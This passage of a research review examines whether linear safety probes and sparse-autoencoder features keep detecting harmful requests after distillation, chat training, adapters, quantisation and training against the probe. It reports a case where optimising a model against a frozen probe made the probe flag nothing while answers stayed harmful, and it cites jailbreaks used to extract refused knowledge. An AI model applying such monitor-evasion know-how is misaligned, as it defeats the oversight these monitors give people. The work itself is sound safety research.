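Tsatsos defines the safety direction as the vector from the mean safe activation to the mean unsafe activation. Distillation rotated it by 30.5° to 35.1°, and chat training rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUC. For the five rotations above 30°, AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. For the two smallest, both about 17°, it rose by 0.006 and 0.027.

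To test whether training had disturbed harmfulness in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Each of the 35 ways to split eight prompt groups into two sets of four gives one label, which records whether a prompt belongs to the first set. The other three labels record whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median.

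After distillation, the safety direction had rotated more than the directions from all 35 group splits in three families and less than all of them in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, by margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length had rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be ordinary for directions in these models after this distillation. The controls do not cover the chat models, where safety training might have a more specific effect.

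Applying the cos θ rule for frozen probes to Tsatsos's average AUCs and cosines gives the third column below.

| Distilled from | Fresh probe | Frozen probe, expected from the angle | Frozen probe, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

Under the rule, rotations of this size lower AUC by only 0.03 to 0.05. The successors are also slightly easier to probe than their base models. In all eight cases, a fresh probe on the successor had a higher AUC than the base model's probe on the base model. The gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.052, so it can be large enough to cancel the loss from rotation. For Qwen2.5-32B, the AUC expected after rotation (0.932) is practically the same as the AUC on the base model (0.931).

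Averaged over folds, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation on the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% the rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions at right angles to the probe's weights. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four families (p = 0.035), and on the chat models the probes did better than predicted in two families and worse in the other two. The study covered too few models and too narrow a range of angles to show that a rotation of 60° would be harmless.

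An earlier run also included checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, against 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works on a changed model.

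### False alarms at the old threshold

Tsatsos used the logistic probe's default threshold of zero, an estimated probability of one half, without tuning it. On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and this false-alarm rate was 38% to 68% when the same probes were moved to the distilled models. The rate must have risen in at least three of the four families, since their rates on the base models (29%, 29% and 35%) are below the lowest rate on any distilled model.

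AUC on the same benchmark changed by no more than 0.042 after distillation, so ranking held up better than the threshold did. The most likely explanation is an upward offset in the scores, because a change of scale alone has no effect at a threshold of zero. Someone who looked only at AUC would have approved a filter that, in the worst family, blocks two thirds of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Moving the threshold would fix an offset but would not help the probe distinguish apparent harm from real harm.

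Part of the problem comes from changing the prompts, not from fine-tuning. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, then applied it to OR-Bench on the same base models. It caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which generally receive lower scores than XSTest's unsafe ones. A tester who changed the model and the prompts at once could easily attribute this drop to the model.

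How far the probes beat a text-only baseline also depends on the prompts. The best baseline is a logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters. On XSTest it reached an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it in every fold of every family, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' lead was 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. For Llama, the probe and baseline intervals overlap. Adding the changes Tsatsos found when transferring the probes gives a lead of roughly 0.07 to 0.19 on the distilled models, so the probes kept a modest advantage after distillation.

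Tsatsos also ran an easier test, comparing toxic prompts with the Alpaca instructions. Every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998, so this test alone would not have shown any of this.

XSTest's labels mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse, and OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation. Tsatsos did not measure whether any model refused or complied, and ran no intervention to test whether the models use the direction the probe detects. Tsatsos trained the probes on only 450 prompts, and both 32-billion-parameter successors, like their base model, ran with weights compressed to four bits.

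All prompts were also raw text, without the chat template that marks where a user's turn begins and ends. This keeps the tokens identical in all three models of a family, so any difference in the activations comes from the weights. But chat models in use normally receive the template, so a frozen probe would have to work with the template as well as with the changed weights.

### Probes that respond to phrasing and trigger words

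The false alarms are consistent with an earlier, more negative result. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's final-layer activation in seven chat models, using public sets of malicious and benign prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets. But naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, scored 84% to 100% on the same task, mostly above 95%.

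Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain trigger words such as "kill".

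The replacement step must have produced some odd prompts, because it asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sound or look like the originals. One example given to GPT-4o turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The probes may have responded to this oddness, which paraphrasing would also remove. The false alarms on XSTest, whose prompts are natural English, are better evidence for the effect of trigger words.

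Wang and colleagues also tested probes on malicious prompts from sources not used in training. Depending on the model and training set, the probes detected between 0% and 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. Both sets contain only malicious prompts, so these accuracies are hit rates at a fixed threshold. Tsatsos's probes caught as little as 19% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts at the XSTest threshold, but still ranked them above the benign ones more often than chance. The drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues report could therefore come partly from a shift in probe scores between datasets. AUCs would be needed to distinguish such a shift from a real loss of discrimination.

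Wang and colleagues ran a small comparison of base and chat models, training new probes on each. Accuracy on AdvBench was 33.1% for the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 34.2% for the chat version. It fell from 46.7% to 41.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 45.7% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. They write that the chat models do marginally better, but accuracy rose only for Gemma. Post-training did not fix the problem in any of the three models.

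Stability alone can be a misleading way to judge a frozen probe. A probe that depends on phrasing will probably transfer well, because fine-tuning is unlikely to stop a model from representing phrasing. Its stable AUC would then show that the original and fine-tuned models represent the shortcut alike, but would be little evidence that the probe detects harmfulness. The models do have better information than phrasing. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset.

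Tsatsos's training set should reduce the problem, since alarming words appear in both of its classes, but it evidently didn't eliminate the problem, given the false alarms on OR-Bench.

### Knowledge that a chat model refuses to state

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested probes for what a model would say on sensitive questions, rather than for a property of the user's request like the probes so far. One such question is the average rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Base models answer these questions, but their chat versions usually refuse. The study covers Gemma-2 2B and 9B and Yi-6B.

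To build a probe, Shrivastava and Holtzman gave the base model the neutral phrase "This document describes" followed by the name of an occupation, country, political figure or invented person. They recorded the activation at the last token and fitted a regularised linear regression to predict the number the base model gives when asked the sensitive question. They applied this regression unchanged to the chat model's activations. To check its predictions, they obtained the chat model's numbers with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a refusal.

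For many pairs of entity type and attribute, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. Transfer worked best for countries and much worse for political figures and invented names, where the chat model's own probe often did poorly too. When both probes did poorly, there may have been no stable linear representation to transfer. Results were also more reliable with a jailbreak that shows five worked examples than with one that asks the model to play an amoral character.

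Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that such probes "sometimes" transfer, though Tsatsos writes "often" when summarizing their work. Like AUC, their measure, the Pearson correlation, can be high even when the predicted numbers are wrong. It stays the same if every prediction is ten points too high or twice as large as it should be. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the probe failed, because the chat model's jailbroken answers may differ from the base model's.

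They also tested whether the decoded values affect the model's behaviour. They asked the chat models to compare up to 15,000 pairs of entities per type ("Which country has a higher level of income inequality?"), derived a ranking from the answers and correlated it with the predictions of probes trained on the chat model. For Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for two attributes of occupations. They take this as evidence that the model uses the information. The correlation is suggestive, but without an intervention on the activations, the ranking and the probe may both depend on something else.

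Whether a probe still works seems to depend on what post-training is meant to change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base and post-trained models and found that the truthfulness direction was highly similar in both, and that the base model's direction worked for interventions on the post-trained model. The refusal direction differed between the two and transferred poorly. One would expect this if post-training teaches a model to refuse but doesn't require much change in how it represents true and false statements. The result also suggests that a harmful-request probe whose direction overlaps with refusal is more likely to fail after post-training than a truth probe.

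### Autoencoders and the tuned lens

Sparse autoencoders use far more of an activation than a single direction. A sparse autoencoder uses two linear maps, an encoder and a decoder, to approximate an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes a strength for each of perhaps 65,536 features and keeps only the largest, say 100, and the decoder adds up the corresponding vectors. Researchers then describe each feature by the texts on which it is active. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so they want to reuse one after fine-tuning.

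In an early test from 2024, which Tsatsos summarises, researchers inserted a base model's dictionary into the corresponding chat model and measured how much of the chat model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. The gap was larger for the share of the activations' variance explained, which was 60.9% for the base dictionary and 69.2% for the chat dictionary. Both comparisons exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which were less than 1% of the total and which the base dictionary could not reconstruct.

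The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. The chat model's weights are unusually far from the base model's, which probably explains the failure. A user could not have told from the term "chat version" that this pair was different.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. They separated the effect of new text from that of new weights. Feeding the base model chat conversations instead of general web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%. The change of input did more harm here than the fine-tuning. Tsatsos kept the input fixed, so Tsatsos's results may cover only the smaller part of the change a probe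 faces when it is moved from a base model to a chat model in use.

The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing in the dictionary test. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models, which leaves less for chat training to change. Three of the four base models in Tsatsos's study are from the Qwen2.5 series, so its results may be more favourable than they would be with a wider range of model families.

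A feature can change meaning even when the dictionary still reconstructs activations well. Galichin and colleagues ran identical web text through the base and chat models and examined the tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still fits but the same features become active in different contexts.

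One test compared the 64 features that respond most strongly to harmful instructions in the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the 64 that do so in the chat version. Only five features appeared on both lists. The features on each list were then combined into an approximate refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list from the chat model's activations while it answered harmful requests reduced the share of safe answers from 1.0 to about 0.1, whereas removing the one built from the base model's list reduced it only to about 0.7.

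A researcher who had named the features based on their behaviour in the base model would therefore have misunderstood several that help control refusal in the chat model, and could not have detected this from the reconstruction error. The size of the effect is less certain. The chat model received its template and the base model received a plain line break, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the format.

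Transfer also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested dictionaries on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. At five layers of the instruction-tuned version, a dictionary from the base model did nearly as well as one trained on the tuned version, but at the deepest layer it did not. If left-to-right models behave the same way, a probe on the last layer is a poor choice for reuse.

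The tuned lens gave an early positive result. Belrose and colleagues applied the maps they had fitted on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens's predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, the researchers found no significant difference between the two lenses. The transferred lens used Vicuna's own unembedding, which means it was not completely frozen. The score also averages over all next-word predictions, so it could stay almost constant even if the one direction that matters to a safety probe had moved.

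### What uncontrolled training leaves open

None of these researchers controlled how their chat or distilled models were trained. Distillation rotated the safety direction further than chat training did in all four of Tsatsos's families, but the chat and distilled models from each base differ in training text, objective and amount of training, and the data can't show which difference caused the larger rotation. Each recipe also produced only one model per base, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the training with a different random seed.

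Released models are also a selected group, because developers seldom publish a version whose training went wrong, and a probe might be most likely to fail on those versions. Outsiders also do not know the full training data. XSTest has been public since 2023, and a developer could have used its prompts, or similar ones, in safety training. That might partly explain why the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their base models, but general safety training or more practice with instructions might also explain it.

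The largest gap is that nobody has an independent record of what a released model represents. The extra false alarms after distillation could occur because the probe's scores shifted or because the model now represents more of those requests as harmful. To tell which, researchers need a model whose change in belief or behaviour they planned and checked themselves.

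## Probes followed through training runs and realigned

Researchers who train the modified model themselves know the training recipe, can test a probe at any point during training, and can repeat the run with another random seed. In their experiments, some frozen probes lost almost no AUC, while others fell to chance. When a probe failed, the information was usually still present in the model, and a linear map fitted without labels could often restore the probe's ranking.

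### Drift during continued training

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports the most severe drift. Hiskias Dingeto fitted probes to a model partway through training and tested them later in the same run. In all three runs, accuracy fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further steps. Dingeto also moved probes between models trained from different random seeds, and in all six pairs they performed at chance. One would expect this, because two such models need not represent the same information along the same coordinates. It is more surprising that 1,500 further steps of training lowered accuracy about as much as a change of seed.

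Dingeto does not name the model in this test. It was probably one of the paper's small transformers, which have 8 layers and 256-dimensional activations and were trained on 120,000 stories that follow a template. Each story fills the template's slots with details such as a name, a place and an object, and a probe has to recover these details from a single activation vector.

The activations still contained the information the old probes had been trained to read. In all nine cases, an affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes to the accuracy they had on the models they were trained on. The nine cases appear to be the three continued runs and the six pairs with different seeds.

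### Fitting and applying the map

To fit such a map, a researcher chooses several thousand texts that played no part in training or testing the probe and runs each one through both models. Each text gives a pair of activations at the same layer and token, h in the original model and h′ in the modified one. Nobody has to label the texts, because the two activations belong together simply by coming from the same text. Least squares then finds the matrix M and the vector m that minimise

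Σ |Mh′ + m − h|²

over all pairs, often with a penalty that keeps the entries of M small. The map runs from the modified model back to the original. To score a new text, the researcher computes h′ and applies the old probe to the mapped activation:

s = w·(Mh′ + m) + b = (Mᵀw)·h′ + w·m + b

The second form is an ordinary linear probe on the modified model, so a realigned monitor takes no more compute to run than the old one.

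Realigning a probe by least squares is the same as training a new probe to reproduce the old probe's scores from the original model on the texts used to fit M. This is because the least-squares solution is linear in the targets, so regressing the old scores w·h on the new activations h′ gives exactly the weights Mᵀw.

A realigned probe therefore keeps the old probe's mistakes, including any response to alarming words. Realignment also treats every systematic change in the scores as drift. If fine-tuning has led the model to represent a class of requests as harmless, and the alignment texts include such requests, the regression will pull their scores back towards the old values as far as a linear map can. This may hide the change that a user wants to find.

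The threshold also needs to be checked separately. If the map explains 80% of the variance in the old scores, the realigned scores spread only 0.89 times as widely around their mean (the square root of 0.8), so a threshold far above the mean will flag fewer cases. How well the map fits depends partly on the number of pairs. For each output coordinate, 7,000 pairs amount to about 27 per regression coefficient when activations have 256 dimensions but only about two when they have 3,584, so the penalty on M matters much more in the larger case.

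Dingeto also tried simpler maps on three of the nine pairs. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can act in only one or four independent directions, recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The best pure rotation recovered about half of it, and a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it, so some stretching or shearing must accompany the rotation. But two of the three pairs were models with different seeds, so only one pair shows the effect of continued training.

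Dingeto relates the result to earlier work on model stitching, which used affine maps to carry features from one language model to another, and infers that probes should transfer the same way. The six pairs with different seeds support this for small models with the same architecture and training data.

### Routine updates to two chat models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on much larger models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found milder damage. Duan trained logistic probes on the last token of the prompt at six layers, repeating each with five random subsamples of the training data, and then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. The others used low-rank adapters trained for general instructions, safety or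 the removal of private information. Duan tested three of the adapters both as separate add-ons and merged into the weights, and one was trained on top of a model already quantised to four bits.

This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and subsample. All probes had an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original model.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
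|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter on a four-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves them. The damage was also similar across training runs. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three different seeds, the median change varied by at most 0.024.

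Duan suggests that quantisation is harmless because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs. This can't be the whole reason, because a model can keep its outputs while its internal coordinates change. A simpler explanation is that quantisation changes each weight only slightly, so the activations stay close to their old values at every layer.

The four kinds of probe differed widely. The last column below converts the median AUCs into d′ using AUC = Φ(d′/√2). It is a rough guide, because the two medians in each row may come from different cases.

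| Probe | Median AUC on the original model | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Approximate loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 12% |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8% |

Part of the sevenfold range in the fourth column, which Duan emphasises, comes from the fixed cut-off of 0.05. The privacy probe starts at an AUC of 0.848 and reaches the cut-off after losing 19% of its separation, whereas a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose 35%. The privacy probe is still the most fragile by a wide margin.

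These rates also understate the effect of fine-tuning, because they include the quantised models, which account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. The privacy probe must therefore have dropped by 0.05 or more in 82% to 86% of the fine-tuned cases.

Duan offers two reasons for this fragility. Some of the adapters directly retrained the model's handling of private information, and a property as narrow as the presence of a phone number may lie along low-variance directions that training easily displaces. The first reason explains little, because in Duan's later repair test the privacy probe's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, only one of which was a privacy adapter.

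The name of the most stable probe is misleading, because its labels, which come from XSTest, record whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. Duan takes the probe's stability after safety training as evidence that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily invalidate the probe that monitors it. But with these labels, the result shows only that the models still separated XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones.

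Even when the median AUC changes little, a monitor that must raise few false alarms can lose more accuracy in catching positives. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median share of positives caught fell by 10 percentage points for harmful requests and by almost 12 for high-stakes situations, even though the AUC for high-stakes situations had barely changed. As usually defined, these figures assume that the threshold is reset using labelled cases from the modified model. Duan does not report the share of positives caught or the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

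### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes labelled data and time, so Duan also tried to predict the change in AUC without testing the modified model. Duan used standard regression methods such as random forests. Their inputs included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's quality on the original model, the length of its weight vector and the distance between the two classes' mean activations. Duan compared these methods with lookup tables that predict the average change in similar cases.

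| Held out from training | Rank correlation, best lookup table | Rank correlation, best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One kind of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The large gain for unseen families is less impressive than it looks. Duan counts separate and merged adapters as two families, although they gave nearly identical results, so when one was held out, its near-duplicate stayed in the training data. The predictor could use the duplicate because its inputs described an adapter's purpose, but a lookup table organised by update or family could not. The gain might be much smaller for a kind of fine-tuning unlike any in the training data.

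The predictor may still be useful for deciding which probes to check first. In Duan's tests, checking the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends the predictor only for setting priorities and says it can't replace a new measurement.

### How complete the repair was

Most of the damaged probes lost AUC because their old weights no longer fit the modified models. Duan trained fresh probes on the modified models in 42 cases, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

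Duan then tested realignment on 216 cases, using prompts separate from the test data to fit one map for each combination of model, update and layer. No repair was needed in 105 cases, and the maps repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and recovered only to 0.71 would pass.

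The recovered AUCs are more convincing than the count. Privacy probes returned to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 on the original models, and harmful-request probes to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. The probes got worse when Duan replaced the map with a random rotation or fitted it on mismatched pairs of texts, so the recovery depends on a real correspondence between the two models' activations.

Duan also reports that no case required recalibrated scores, but the test could not have detected such a need because recalibration does not change AUC. Duan's formula for the map has a matrix but no constant term, so the map may leave an offset uncorrected. The study is good evidence that realignment restores the probe's ranking of examples, but it does not show whether the old threshold works again.

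### When a fresh probe fails too

Realignment cannot help if the modified model no longer encodes the information linearly. Dingeto produced such a case by first making certain content unusually easy to decode. During further pre-training of Pythia-160M, a small language model, Dingeto attached linear classifiers to the layer 6 activations and added their error to the training loss, which rewarded the model for keeping 64 chosen words decodable. Newly trained probes then detected whether one of these words had occurred in the recent text with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a control model.

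Dingeto then trained both models on ordinary text without the extra term and fitted a new probe at each stage. The table gives the average AUC for one of the two groups of chosen words.

| Steps without the extra term | Model trained to keep the words decodable | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 |

Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, or about 16 million tokens. The decline was the same on unseen text from the original training distribution, so new subject matter did not cause it. Applying the extra term at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.849.

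In the control column, the same training had no effect on information the model carried anyway, presumably because it helped predict text. Content that was present only because an objective rewarded it faded once that objective was removed. If the same holds for larger models, a safety probe that relies on a distinction created by one stage of training could lose that distinction in the next. Dingeto ran each condition only once, on a model with 160 million parameters, so this remains a hypothesis.

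Dingeto's other objective, which pulls activations towards their reconstruction from a probe's output, also removed decodable content at every strength tested. Freshly trained probes failed too. The model still predicted text as well as before, so checking the quality of its output would not have revealed the loss.

### Training on the probe's own score

Fine-tuning can also use the probe's score as its training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on Mistral 7B Instruct and on a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. The researchers fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and an update to its low-rank adapter reduced the average over all answer tokens of

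max(0, 1 + s)

where s is the probe's score and positive values indicate harm. A second term discouraged changes in the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

This loss applies to both harmless and harmful answers, and it reaches zero once every token scores −1 or less. The model can minimize it by moving all activations opposite to w, and did so when the probe was frozen. The mean scores of both classes fell together until the probe flagged no harmful answers. The answers remained harmful, with an average harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

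A new probe fitted after training still reached an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The change was almost entirely an offset. The frozen probe's ranking may have survived, but the researchers do not report its AUC.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared several ways of training Gemma-3-1B. Their probes used the model's average activation over its own answer to predict whether a separate text classifier would label that answer toxic. Preference training used either the text classifier or the probes to pick the better of the model's answers. Supervised training on toxic comments used the probes' toxicity estimate as an added penalty. The table compares old probes not used in the training with fresh ones.

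| Training | Signal | Toxic answers | AUC, old probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference | One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference | Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised | No penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | One probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised | Ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

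The lowest AUCs came from preference training that never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score creates training pressure to keep the relevant features, whereas choosing them by text does not. They also conclude that retraining probes recovers high accuracy, but in the first row the retrained probes did worse than the old ones.

A shortage of toxic answers may explain the result in that row. If the fresh probes were again trained on 500 answers, only about 55 would have been toxic. If the AUCs were computed from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, they include only about 11 toxic answers and have a standard error of roughly 0.07. The study also used only one seed, so the differences between the preference runs are weak evidence.

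Wehner and Fritz believe that the probe penalty mainly lowers the scores without changing their order, and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The scores of both classes shifted on Mistral and Llama, which fits that explanation.

### Whether a probe turned by 90° measures the same thing

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a different effect of training when the probe is refitted after every update. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, and the probe's weights turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction. At that angle the old and new weights have no direction in common, so the new probe may no longer measure harmfulness.

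The angle alone isn't enough to determine this. If training changes the model's coordinates through an invertible map, the probe's weights may have to rotate a lot to give every text the same score as before. Weights can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model's training. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to one unmodified model, each on a different set of 500 answers, and the average cosine between their weights was only 0.25, an angle of about 76°. In such a high-dimensional space, many directions can separate the same two classes.

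That comparison does not explain the whole 90°. Every refit on Mistral and Llama used the same labelled answers, so differences between samples did not contribute to the angle. The researchers do not report how far a probe turns when refitted to an unchanged model, which would show how much of the angle comes from the training.

Performance on other data is better evidence. The researchers tested the new probes on harmful prompts from one benchmark and harmless prompts from two others, including XSTest, whose prompts contain alarming words. AUC was 0.96 on Mistral and 0.97 on Llama, compared with 0.96 on both original models. Each figure comes from the best layer, which inflates it slightly. Still, the results suggest that the new direction generalises about as well as the old one.

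When asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama model wrote a dessert recipe. A new probe scored the text as harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers think this shows that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the probe might equally be responding to an alarming word rather than to the concept, a fault shared by many probes on unmodified models.

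The labels also limit what the probe can show, because they describe fixed texts. A fresh probe's success means that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when processing it, but doesn't show whether the model represents its own answer as harmful while writing it. One could test whether the two probes measure the same construct by comparing the old probe's scores in the original model with the new probe's scores in the modified one, text by text, on texts that are harmful but use harmless-sounding words, or the reverse. The researchers report no such comparison.

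### A ranking that lasted through pre-training

Some probes lose little performance as training continues. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, without having it write an answer. Their best probe is a small transformer that reads activations from every layer. One fitted at step 200,000 of OLMo-3-7B's pre-training had an average AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the end of pre-training. On Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe fitted at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000.

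The predicted probabilities degraded more than the ranking. On Apertus, the mean squared error of the early probe rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A fresh probe at the final step had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase comes from a harder prediction task and the rest from using an old probe.

A further test raises doubts about what these probes measure. Liu and colleagues damaged the OLMo model by adding random noise to its weights, which lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, yet its AUC stayed above 0.75. This would happen if the probe mainly measured how hard a question is, since hard questions remain harder than easy ones when the model gets worse. A text-only baseline would help test this explanation, but the study does not include one.

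Linear probes averaged an AUC of only 0.58 on this task, and Liu and colleagues do not report how well those probes transfer to later checkpoints. The result therefore can't show whether a linear safety probe would last as long.

### Why probes decayed here but survived distillation

Tsatsos's frozen probes kept their AUC through distillation on 800,000 samples, while Dingeto's were useless after 1,500 steps. Several differences in training could explain this.

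| Study | Model | Training after the probe was calibrated | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto | Probably 8 layers, 256 dimensions | 1,500 more steps of initial training | Near chance |
| Duan | 2 and 7 billion parameters, chat | Low-rank adapters | Median AUC change of −0.037 to −0.057 |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion parameters, base | Most of pre-training | AUC change of −0.013 and −0.039 |
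| Tsatsos | 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly base | Distillation | AUC change of −0.011 to +0.010 |

The stage of training most likely explains Dingeto's result. A small model's coordinates are unlikely to stay fixed while it is still learning its task. If the drift test used batches of 128, as the paper's main runs on synthetic stories did, 1,500 steps covered 192,000 stories, more than the entire training set. Distillation, by contrast, starts from a model that has already finished a long pre-training run.

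The learning rate may also have contributed. Dingeto's main runs on the stories used 3 × 10⁻⁴, six times the rate used to train Mistral and Llama on probe scores. But these studies also differ in model size and stage, and nobody varied the three factors separately.

None of this explains why Duan found so much more damage than Tsatsos. Both studied pre-trained models of similar size, some from the same Qwen2.5 series. The difference seems to come more from the choice of probe than from the training. Both studies include a probe for unsafe XSTest prompts. In Duan's repair test, that probe's median AUC fell by 0.001 to 0.010 after fine-tuning, which is within the range Tsatsos found. Duan's large drops were mostly in probes for other properties, especially private information.

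Duan's probes use the last token of the prompt, whereas Tsatsos averages over the last eight. Averaging may smooth out changes that affect only one position. The choice of layer probably matters less, because Duan found that adapters damaged probes at most of the six layers tested.

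## Tests on models whose trained-in change is known

The experimenter chooses what to train into a model organism, so they can predict which probe scores should change. If training implants the claim that a certain company exists, a truth probe may score that claim higher afterwards, but its scores for statements about translation or geography should not change. If those scores also change, either the probe has drifted or the training changed more than the experimenter intended.

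Researchers can know what a model was trained on without knowing how the training changed it, though. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on number sequences that earlier researchers had designed to make models broadly misaligned, but none of the four became misaligned. Training on ordinary maths exercises, meant as a harmless control, pushed one of the models over the study's threshold for dangerous behaviour at nine checkpoints. A model with a deliberately trained-in change therefore needs to have its behaviour tested before anyone uses it to judge a probe.

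### Truth probes on models with implanted beliefs

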